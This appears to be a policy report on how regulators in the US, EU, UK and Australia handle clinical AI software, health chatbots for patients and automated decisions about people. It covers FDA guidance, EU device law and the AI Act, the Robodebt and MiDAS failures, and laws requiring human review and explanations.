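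### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA's 2022 guidance classified software as a medical device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation, because it directed the doctor instead of offering options. Under the 2026 guidance, such software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA could reverse this policy, called "enforcement discretion", without a new act of Congress.

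The exception makes sense when a longer list would only add treatments no doctor should choose. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians also did at least as well with a single recommendation as with a list of options. The exception's weakness is that the developer has to decide when only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees one recommendation may not be able to tell whether the software left out good alternatives.

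The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, and so does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

For example, the FDA will not enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart. It will regulate software that uses the same information to predict the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The two could be equally accurate, but a doctor who doubts a long-term risk score can repeat the blood pressure reading next week, while one who reads that a heart attack may be hours away has to act on the prediction or ignore it.

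The guidance treats other functions the same way. Software that sorts patients with chronic back pain into conservative care or referral to a surgeon can go unregulated, but not if it does this for acute back pain after an injury. Software that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant can also go unregulated, unlike software that predicts death during the operation.

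These distinctions depend on how much time the medical problem allows for a decision, and an employer may give the doctor less time than that. Software that makes recommendations for chronic back pain would still qualify if a clinic gave doctors only one minute to consider each one.

### Patient software that reaches users without review

Software that legally counts as a device is not always reviewed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has published enforcement discretion policies for various types of device software, and developers can find it hard to tell whether their software is a device.

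The FDA's policy on mobile apps has for years listed patient software that it does not intend to regulate. The list includes programs that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor, and questionnaires that suggest which kind of health facility to visit. These are close to the two tasks in the trial by Bean and colleagues. The FDA wrote the policy when symptom checkers were mostly fixed questionnaires, which a company could test far more fully than a chatbot.

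A separate policy covers low-risk "general wellness" products, such as those that encourage exercise or better sleep. Companies are usually the first to judge which category their product falls into. A spokesperson for Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, told MedTech Dive that the company had evaluated its generative AI feature against the FDA's guidance and concluded that the feature needed no submission before launch. Dexcom had needed FDA clearance for Stelo, its over-the-counter glucose monitor.

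General-purpose chatbots can also avoid review because US law defines a device by its intended use, and a company can offer a chatbot for every subject without claiming that it diagnoses disease. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Even with such a disclaimer, the FDA can infer an intended medical use from advertising and other evidence. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the US health law firm Hall Render, advises companies to consider what their tools realistically produce as well as what they claim.

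A small company whose app claims to adjust insulin doses can expect regulators to review it, while a chatbot that answers questions about insulin doses for millions of people may never be reviewed. Because review depends on what a company claims its product does, companies have a reason to claim less, and a person asking about their insulin will probably not notice the difference between the claims.

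In late 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The consultancy Innolitics counts one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, which may explain the different counts. By either count, the FDA had reviewed almost none of the generative AI that patients were using.

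### The FDA's grid for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper suggests placing each device function on a grid. One axis runs from information that does not direct the reader, to information that does, to action under a professional's supervision, to fully autonomous action. The other ranks the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

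Three of the FDA's examples, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes them, fall in quite different places:

| Function | Activity | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Gives information | Low |
| Advises someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department | Gives information that directs action | High |
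| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Acts autonomously | Lower than for starting clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke |

Software can therefore pose a serious risk even if it only produces words, and a modest one even if it writes prescriptions. The grid doesn't specify how much weight to give autonomy relative to severity, so it doesn't clearly rank the chest pain adviser against the strep prescriber.

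According to Hall Render, an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive, which fits the evidence that general warnings do little to change how people use an answer. Someone who reads "this is probably a tension headache, rest in a dark room, and talk to your doctor if you are worried" has still received advice to stay at home.

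A chatbot might also drift over a long conversation, from explaining what blood pressure is to telling the user to skip a pill. The FDA is considering whether to assess realistic conversations as a whole. It is also considering the harm of sending people to care that is more or less urgent than they need. ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

### Where the reader fits on the grid

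The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the FDA's paper also covers generalists who use tools in place of specialists. The 2016 law does not distinguish between generalists and specialists. The FDA says that asking whether users know enough to evaluate an output is consistent with the law's independent-review criterion, though the paper does not change how the agency applies that criterion.

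Innolitics reports that functions for patients may rank higher on the consequences axis. Software that measures something or processes a signal could also rank higher, since users often can't verify its result. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this could apply even when such software doesn't direct anyone to act.

Using the consequences axis for this purpose combines two problems. A wrong answer about chest pain is equally dangerous whether a cardiologist or a patient receives it, but the cardiologist is more likely to catch it. The two problems also have different remedies. A developer can help a reader who can't check an answer by adding a reviewer or asking better questions, but neither makes a missed heart attack less severe. A third axis for the reader's ability to check would be clearer, though harder to draw.

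### What evidence the FDA might ask for

Developers would first test the finished product on a large set of cases, much as doctors sit examinations. They would then confirm its performance in one of five ways, which become more demanding from first to last:

- running it on records of real patients;
- running it in a clinic with its outputs hidden from staff;
- having it talk to actors playing patients;
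- having clinicians judge its work on real cases;
- running a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

Riskier functions would need stronger evidence, and many products might never need a prospective study.

Nobody acts on the software's output in the first two methods, so they can show how often it is wrong but not how many errors readers catch. Tests with actors add a conversation, but trained actors with a script may describe symptoms much better than real users do. The examination stage would include communication, health literacy and automation bias, but testers could still examine what the software writes without finding out what people do after reading it. A chatbot for patients could therefore pass several of the proposed tests and still fail its users, as the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial did.

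Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device companies, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch covers one version of a model and one group of people, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. That is a good argument for monitoring, especially since models change often.

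The case for letting monitoring replace studies of patients is weaker. The methods under discussion are repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of a sample of real conversations, and checks for declining performance. A clinician may read in a transcript that the chatbot told someone with a severe headache to rest, but won't know whether that person went to hospital anyway or died at home unless the developer follows up with users. A hospital tool is easier to monitor because the hospital often has the patient's later records.

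### Disagreements over the discussion paper

The discussion paper is neither policy nor draft policy, and the FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA followed a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices with an action plan in 2021, and key guidance came years later. Covington also notes that the new paper does not settle which functions are devices, or how positions on the grid relate to the three existing device classes. Many general-purpose chatbots could therefore remain outside the framework.

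The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health providers and device companies all commented.

In a dispute over software for patients, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, urged the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier just because a patient uses it. It wants the agency to consider how an output leads to a clinical action, including how urgent the action is and whether a qualified person reviews the output first. For example, it compares a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication.

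The Chamber is right that these two tools carry different risks. The evidence on lay users supports the distinction, since chatbots seem to help most reliably when a doctor's visit follows. But the second tool in the Chamber's example is risky partly because the patient can't check its advice, which is why the FDA considers who the reader is. The FDA could presume that functions for patients are riskier unless the developer shows that a professional will see the output in time or that ordinary users handle it well. If it presumed the opposite, patients might be the first to discover that the safeguard did not work.

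Another dispute is about where to set the boundaries between categories. The Chamber agrees that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive, but complains that developers don't know what does. It wants objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. Without them, two companies might classify similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. A continuum of directiveness avoids sharp boundaries but makes objective criteria harder to write, so it is hard to meet both of the Chamber's requests.

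The Chamber also objects to testing for general "competency", because a model that passes may seem to have a doctor's broad abilities. It prefers tests of particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Such tests would suit lay users well if lay users took part in them, because a chatbot can be good at naming conditions but poor at finding out where the pain is.

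Providers and developers also disagree over responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for their tools' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for a model's error rate, which a single clinic could hardly measure, but weaker for how often clinicians catch the errors, which also depends on how much time and training their employer gives them.

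Some of these disagreements predate the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing tools were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update them.

### The international risk categories

For advice on risk, the FDA's January guidance refers developers to a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The forum published the framework in 2014 for "software as a medical device" (SaMD), meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. It sorts software into four categories, of which IV has the greatest impact on patients:

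| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The rows resemble the FDA's consequences axis, and the columns resemble its activity axis but don't extend to autonomous action. But the forum explicitly counts a serious situation as critical if lay users use the software without support from a specialised professional.

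This moves the software up one category in every column of the table. Software that diagnoses a serious condition is in category III if a specialist uses it and in category IV if a patient uses it alone. The rule changes nothing in non-serious situations, where even a poor check does limited harm. It also depends on whether the patient has professional support, not only on who uses the software, so it addresses much of the Chamber's objection.

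The rule is hard to apply to symptom checkers because someone must first know how serious the situation is. A person with a headache uses one because they don't know whether they have a tension headache or a bleed in the brain. A cautious developer would have to classify such a tool by the worst condition it might miss. The categories are also recommendations, which have legal force only where a country adopts them.

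### European device law

The European Union (EU) has no equivalent of the US exemption for professionals' software. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a software function that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even when it only supports a doctor's prescription. In the US, the FDA lists drug interaction alerts among the functions that can be exempt from device regulation.

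The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies devices mainly by their purpose and potential harm. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Rule 11 does not mention who reads the output, so a diagnostic program would normally fall in the same class whether it is for doctors or patients.

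The intended user matters later, when the manufacturer has to show that the device is safe. The regulation defines a lay person as someone without formal education in a relevant field of healthcare or medicine. A device for lay people has to perform properly given their skills and likely variations in their technique and surroundings. Its instructions must be easy for them to understand and apply. The manufacturer also has to reduce, as far as possible and appropriate, the risk that they will misinterpret the results.

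Where appropriate, the device should also let the lay user verify that it is working properly when they use it, and should warn them if it has failed to give a valid result. A user can check a blood glucose meter with a test solution whose glucose level is known. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, because a correct answer to a test question about the capital of France is little evidence that its next answer about chest pain will be correct. The nearest equivalent may be a system that withholds answers it is likely to get wrong, if it can identify them.

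European law thus requires more than US law of software that the American exemption covers, and it states more clearly what lay users need. Both leave a large gap because whether software is a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. A general-purpose chatbot can stay outside the rules if its manufacturer claims no medical purpose for it.

### Home tests and non-prescription drugs

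Regulators have long dealt with products that work well for professionals but may not for everyone else. They ask companies that make home tests and non-prescription drugs to study how ordinary people use them.

In 2012 the FDA approved OraQuick, the first HIV test that people could carry out entirely at home. The user swabs their gums, puts the swab in a tube of liquid and reads the lines that appear. In studies, the version for professionals had detected more than 99% of infections, but when untrained people used the test on themselves, it detected about 92%. Out of 1,000 infected people, the home test would miss about 80 and the professional test fewer than 10.

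The FDA still approved the test because it could reach people who did not know they were infected and might never have gone to a clinic. The packaging explained that a negative result could be wrong, and the company ran a 24-hour telephone line for users. Laboratory testing could not have shown how well the test worked when untrained people used it. EU law on home tests likewise requires manufacturers to provide results from studies with the intended users.

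Genetic reports are a closer precedent for AI advice, because the customer receives only information. In 2017 the FDA allowed 23andMe to sell reports on the genetic risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease, without a doctor's involvement. The company had to show both that its laboratory results were accurate and that customers understood the reports. In its study, people understood more than 90% of the information. Such high comprehension is easier to achieve when everyone with the same result gets the same tested text than when a chatbot writes each answer separately.

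Users of non-prescription drugs face a harder decision, because they have to work out whether the drug is right for them. Companies that want to sell a prescription drug without a prescription may need three kinds of study. A label comprehension study tests whether people understand the packaging. A self-selection study tests whether they can tell if the drug suits them, given their own health. An actual-use study records what people do when they can buy and take the drug much as they would in ordinary life.

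A drug can fail these studies even when nobody doubts that it works. In 2005 and 2007, the FDA's advisers voted against selling lovastatin, a well-known cholesterol drug, without a prescription. Many people in the company's studies had misjudged whether they should take it. The drug's effects were the same with or without a doctor, so the problem was how well people made a decision that a doctor would otherwise have made for them.

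Software may help with that decision. In a 2024 trial by Nissen and colleagues, 1,196 people answered questions about their health and cholesterol levels in a web app, which assessed whether they could take rosuvastatin, a similar drug. Its initial result matched a clinician's judgement for about 91% of them. The questions were fixed and covered one drug, so the researchers could test the app on the decision it was meant to support.

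### An equivalent test for AI advice

A comparable test of AI advice would measure what people do after using it. Participants would need to resemble the expected users, including people who read poorly or know little about medicine. They would describe the problem in their own words and carry out the whole conversation with the AI, and researchers would compare their final action with what doctors judged to be right. A control group would use whatever they normally use for medical advice.

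Each of the three kinds of drug study has a counterpart for patient software. A comprehension study would ask users how urgent the advice was and what should make them seek help sooner. It would test, for example, whether they could follow a reply telling them to check their ketones and go to hospital if the reading was high. A self-selection study would test whether people recognised when they should stop typing and call an ambulance. An actual-use study would follow people with real symptoms for some days after they used the software.

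To measure how often people catch errors, researchers would also have to include some wrong answers. They could do this with written cases but hardly with real symptoms, since it would be unethical to tell a person with chest pain to stay at home. Regulators would therefore need studies with written cases to show whether people catch errors, and studies with real symptoms to show how people behave when the decision is real.

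Setting the pass mark would be difficult. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people chose the right action about 43% of the time whether they used a chatbot or not. A strict standard, such as 90%, would have failed all three chatbots, along with the search engines and websites people would use instead. A standard of "no worse than what people do now" would have passed chatbots whose users were wrong more than half the time. The OraQuick decision suggests a compromise, which is to require that a tool leave people better off overall and keep its most dangerous errors below a fixed limit.

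Showing that software meets even a modest limit on dangerous errors requires a fairly large study. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of users with an emergency fail to seek urgent care, researchers would need to study about 299 users with emergencies and find no failures. If one user failed to seek urgent care, the researchers would need about 473. If emergencies made up 5% of ordinary use, a study would have to recruit about 6,000 users to include 299 emergencies. Developers would therefore probably rely on written cases for much of this evidence.

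Chatbots are even harder to test because users can ask them anything, whereas a home HIV test checks only for HIV. A developer could seek approval for one kind of advice at a time, perhaps starting with sore throats or rashes, and have the system refer other questions to a professional. Limiting the chatbot's scope this way would make it less useful, especially to people without access to a professional.

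A company might also replace the model behind a chatbot several times in a year, while two OraQuick kits bought a year apart should work the same way. The FDA's paper suggests repeating the benchmark tests after a change, which would show whether the new model's answers are still accurate. But people might use the new model differently if it asked fewer questions or sounded more confident, and only another study with untrained users would show whether they still chose the right action.

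## What protects people from automated decisions they cannot check?

A developer can test a health chatbot on the kind of people who will use it, but many people affected by automated decisions never use the system. A lender, an employer or a benefits agency runs it, and the person affected may see only a letter with the result. They did not choose the system and often can't go elsewhere. Several laws now give such people a right to a human decision, an explanation or an appeal. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the serious harm that can result when people have to disprove an automated decision themselves.

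### Robodebt

In Australia, the amount of income support a person receives depends on what they earn each fortnight, which they report during the year. The tax office has a separate record of how much each employer paid them over the year. In 2015 the government adopted a proposal from the Department of Human Services to compare the two records and recover overpayments. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in 2022, the scheme examined records as far back as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging.

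Averaging spreads a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. This is accurate for someone with a steady wage, but not for someone who worked part of the year and claimed support for the rest.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) A woman works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports no earnings for the other 13 fortnights, and receives A$6,500 in benefits. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of

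13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850

In fact she owes nothing. The error was in the rule that combined her annual income with her fortnightly reports. Both were recorded correctly, so correcting her data would not have helped her.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that the many recipients who didn't work standard full-time hours were unlikely to have stable earnings. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford had warned about income averaging in 2017 and remembered thinking at the time that the department could not possibly be using it.

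Before Robodebt, officials usually treated a mismatch between the two records as a reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the recipient and asked them to confirm or correct the figures. If they did not reply, or could not produce the evidence, the system could apply the average. Someone might therefore need payslips from a job five years earlier at a café that had since closed. Early letters did not include the scheme's helpline number.

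Many recipients knew they had reported their earnings honestly. Of the four things a real check requires, they mainly lacked independent evidence that the department would accept and the authority to stop the debt. Automation also removed a practical limit on the harm by letting the department increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The royal commission heard from mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

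Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging probably did not comply with the law, and in 2017 a tribunal began to overturn debts based on it. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it also conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. It announced refunds in 2020 and later settled class actions. In the most recent settlement, in September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

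The commission's July 2023 report called the Robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal", as Albanese quotes it in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

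Robodebt applied a simple rule written by people and involved no machine learning. The case still matters for AI because the recipients' difficulty came from who held the evidence and who had to produce it, and they would have faced the same difficulty if a trained model had calculated the debt. Robodebt took more than four years to stop, even though it was easier to challenge than many AI systems would be, because anyone with the right payslips could redo the sums on a calculator.

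### When a score counts as a decision

Many legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation may be able to avoid them by having a person approve the result. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

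In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made the rule harder to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, named in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

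Nobody seriously disputed that the credit score was automated or that a refusal of credit was significant. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that it was less clear whether the score itself was a decision. The court held that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low.

The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If the bank's decision were the only one that counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have the information. Treating the score itself as a decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which has that information. It also prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, without the person having to object first.

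The judgment leaves open how strongly a lender has to rely on a score, and counting how often the lender agrees with the score would not settle this. If a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be copying the score, or they may be reading each file carefully and reaching the same conclusion. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong scores that staff overrule, would help distinguish the two, but a lender has little reason to measure it.

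### Tests of human involvement in the UK, California and Colorado

The UK used to have the same Article 22, but has relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can automate most significant decisions. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and judging this requires considering how far the decision came from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The Act doesn't define the term further. European regulators were more specific in their older guidance on the GDPR, which said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should look at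 all the relevant data.

California's privacy agency approved rules on automated decisions in July 2025 (Wagner, 2025, *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*). From 1 January 2027, they will cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care by the larger businesses and data traders that California's privacy law regulates. These businesses will generally have to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the result.

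An earlier draft also covered scores that a human reviewer used as a primary factor, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained that the agency had narrowed the rules to reduce costs for business. Under the final version, a loan officer could follow the score in nearly every case without the rules applying, as long as the officer understands the score, reads the rest of the file and is free to disagree. In the EU, the same score might count as the decision.

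California's test covers most of what a reviewer needs, but does not mention time. Littler, an employment law firm, concedes that adequate human involvement may be impractical when software ranks thousands of online applicants for a few jobs. Reviewers who have the authority to overrule software may also rarely use it. Clerks in Poland's job centres changed the category the software assigned to an unemployed person in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch, a research organisation, attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

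A 2024 Colorado act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated outputs that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, homes, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. An output does so if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a decision outside the law.

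After an adverse decision, the person can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The law's definition is unusually demanding. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output's limitations and main factors. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Under this rule, a Robodebt reviewer would have had to look at any available payslips or employer records, not just check that the computer had divided by 26 correctly.

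| Law | When it applies | Main protection | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The system decides alone, or someone else draws strongly on its score | Prohibition with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No meaningful human involvement | Notice, human intervention and a right to contest | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | No adequate human involvement | Usually an opt-out or a human appeal | Obligations start on 1 January 2027 |
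| Colorado SB 26-189 | The output materially influences the decision | Explanation, correction of data and human review | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the day the law takes effect. The office published a first draft in August and an interim draft on 6 October. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the proposed rules would make human review a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. On behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for more time in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, requesting at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

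Enforcement may also be lenient in other ways. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, explains that until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. The act does not give individuals a new right to sue. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as 1 January.

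### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design and use AI systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. These include systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess people for jobs, credit or public benefits. A separate provision classifies AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices, as high-risk.

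Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of what the Act calls "automation bias", interpret the system's output, override that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

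This list is more complete than those in most laws, but it describes what overseers should be able to do without setting a minimum for how many errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias also offers only modest protection, since faulty recommendations misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The exemption can apply if the system does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares material for an assessment. Examples include software that files and indexes applications and software that checks whether a teacher's grades have departed from their usual pattern. The exemption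 never covers systems that profile people.

How well people are protected depends a lot on what counts as preparation. If software translates a benefit application, the official can still consult the original. But if it summarises a forty-page file and omits a letter from the claimant's doctor, an official who reads only the summary has no way to notice the omission. Developers make the first assessment of whether their own system's work counts as preparation, and they have to document it.

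Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) treats the EU AI Act as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI recommendations. That may be too optimistic for many patients, because Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk under medical device rules instead. The GDPR may not help either because, as Ankolekar points out, a clinician usually remains the formal decision-maker. Human oversight meant to protect patients can therefore also weaken their claim to an explanation.

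These rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to help people much before the end of 2027.

Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the EU AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such systems. A law that covers any kind of automation is more useful to the person who receives the debt notice than one that covers only AI.

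### Does human oversight make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them depend on people being able to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't do.

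His second, more troubling argument is that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes matters worse, because it gives an agency a reason to adopt a system that would otherwise look too unreliable or unfair to use. The public worries less because a person seems to be in charge. When the system fails, people blame the official overseeing it rather than those who chose and designed it.

Green wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans. The public or its representatives should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it. Green does not propose removing the officials.

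One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which laws can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that oversight can work if overseers have real power over the outcome, adequate access to relevant information, control over their own behaviour and the right intentions. Colorado's requirement to look at primary evidence is an attempt to write one of these conditions into law. Defenders of oversight can also point out that agencies seldom have good evidence about their purely human decisions, so Green's standard could block an algorithm that was better than the officials it replaced.

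Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. According to Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), the agency later found that 85% of the 40,195 accusations the software made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some involvement. The lower error rate is only rough evidence that staff helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Even if staff did help, a law that accepted any human involvement as a safeguard would still have allowed almost 10,000 false accusations.

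Green seems right that requiring human involvement does little good without evidence that the humans catch errors. His argument is weaker against a requirement that reviewers consult something other than the output. Officials who only approved Robodebt's averages would have passed nearly all of them and made the scheme look more careful than it was. Requiring them to obtain pay records for each case would have exposed many of the errors, and would have made the scheme too slow and expensive to run at 20,000 cases a week.

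### What an explanation allows a person to do

An explanation helps most when it names a fact that the person knows. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes examples of notices that companies might send. In one, an organisation refuses to help an applicant with the costs of buying a home because their income is above the $75,000 limit. An applicant who earned $60,000 could see the mistake and prove it with a tax return.

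In another example, an insurer rejects a home insurance claim partly because of "inferences" about how likely the customer is to make future claims, based on where they live. The customer can confirm their address but can't check the inference. They may learn enough to argue that the reason is unfair, which is useful but doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. A third notice would tell a tenant that they had a risk score of 82 out of 100 for damaging property. The tenant can do little with this number without knowing how other tenants scored, or how many with such scores caused damage.

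The draft would at least prevent the vaguest answers, such as a company simply referring to its internal standards. A company would break the law if it could not accurately explain the main reasons why its system had influenced the decision. The CJEU ruled similarly in 2025, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. It held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result.

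Many people will struggle with even a good explanation. Ankolekar cites figures showing that 22% to 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and argues that more technical detail can make patients defer to the doctor. She suggests that an explanation should cover the system's recommendation, confidence and important limitations, as well as the alternatives. She also suggests that developers should test whether patients can answer questions about these afterwards.

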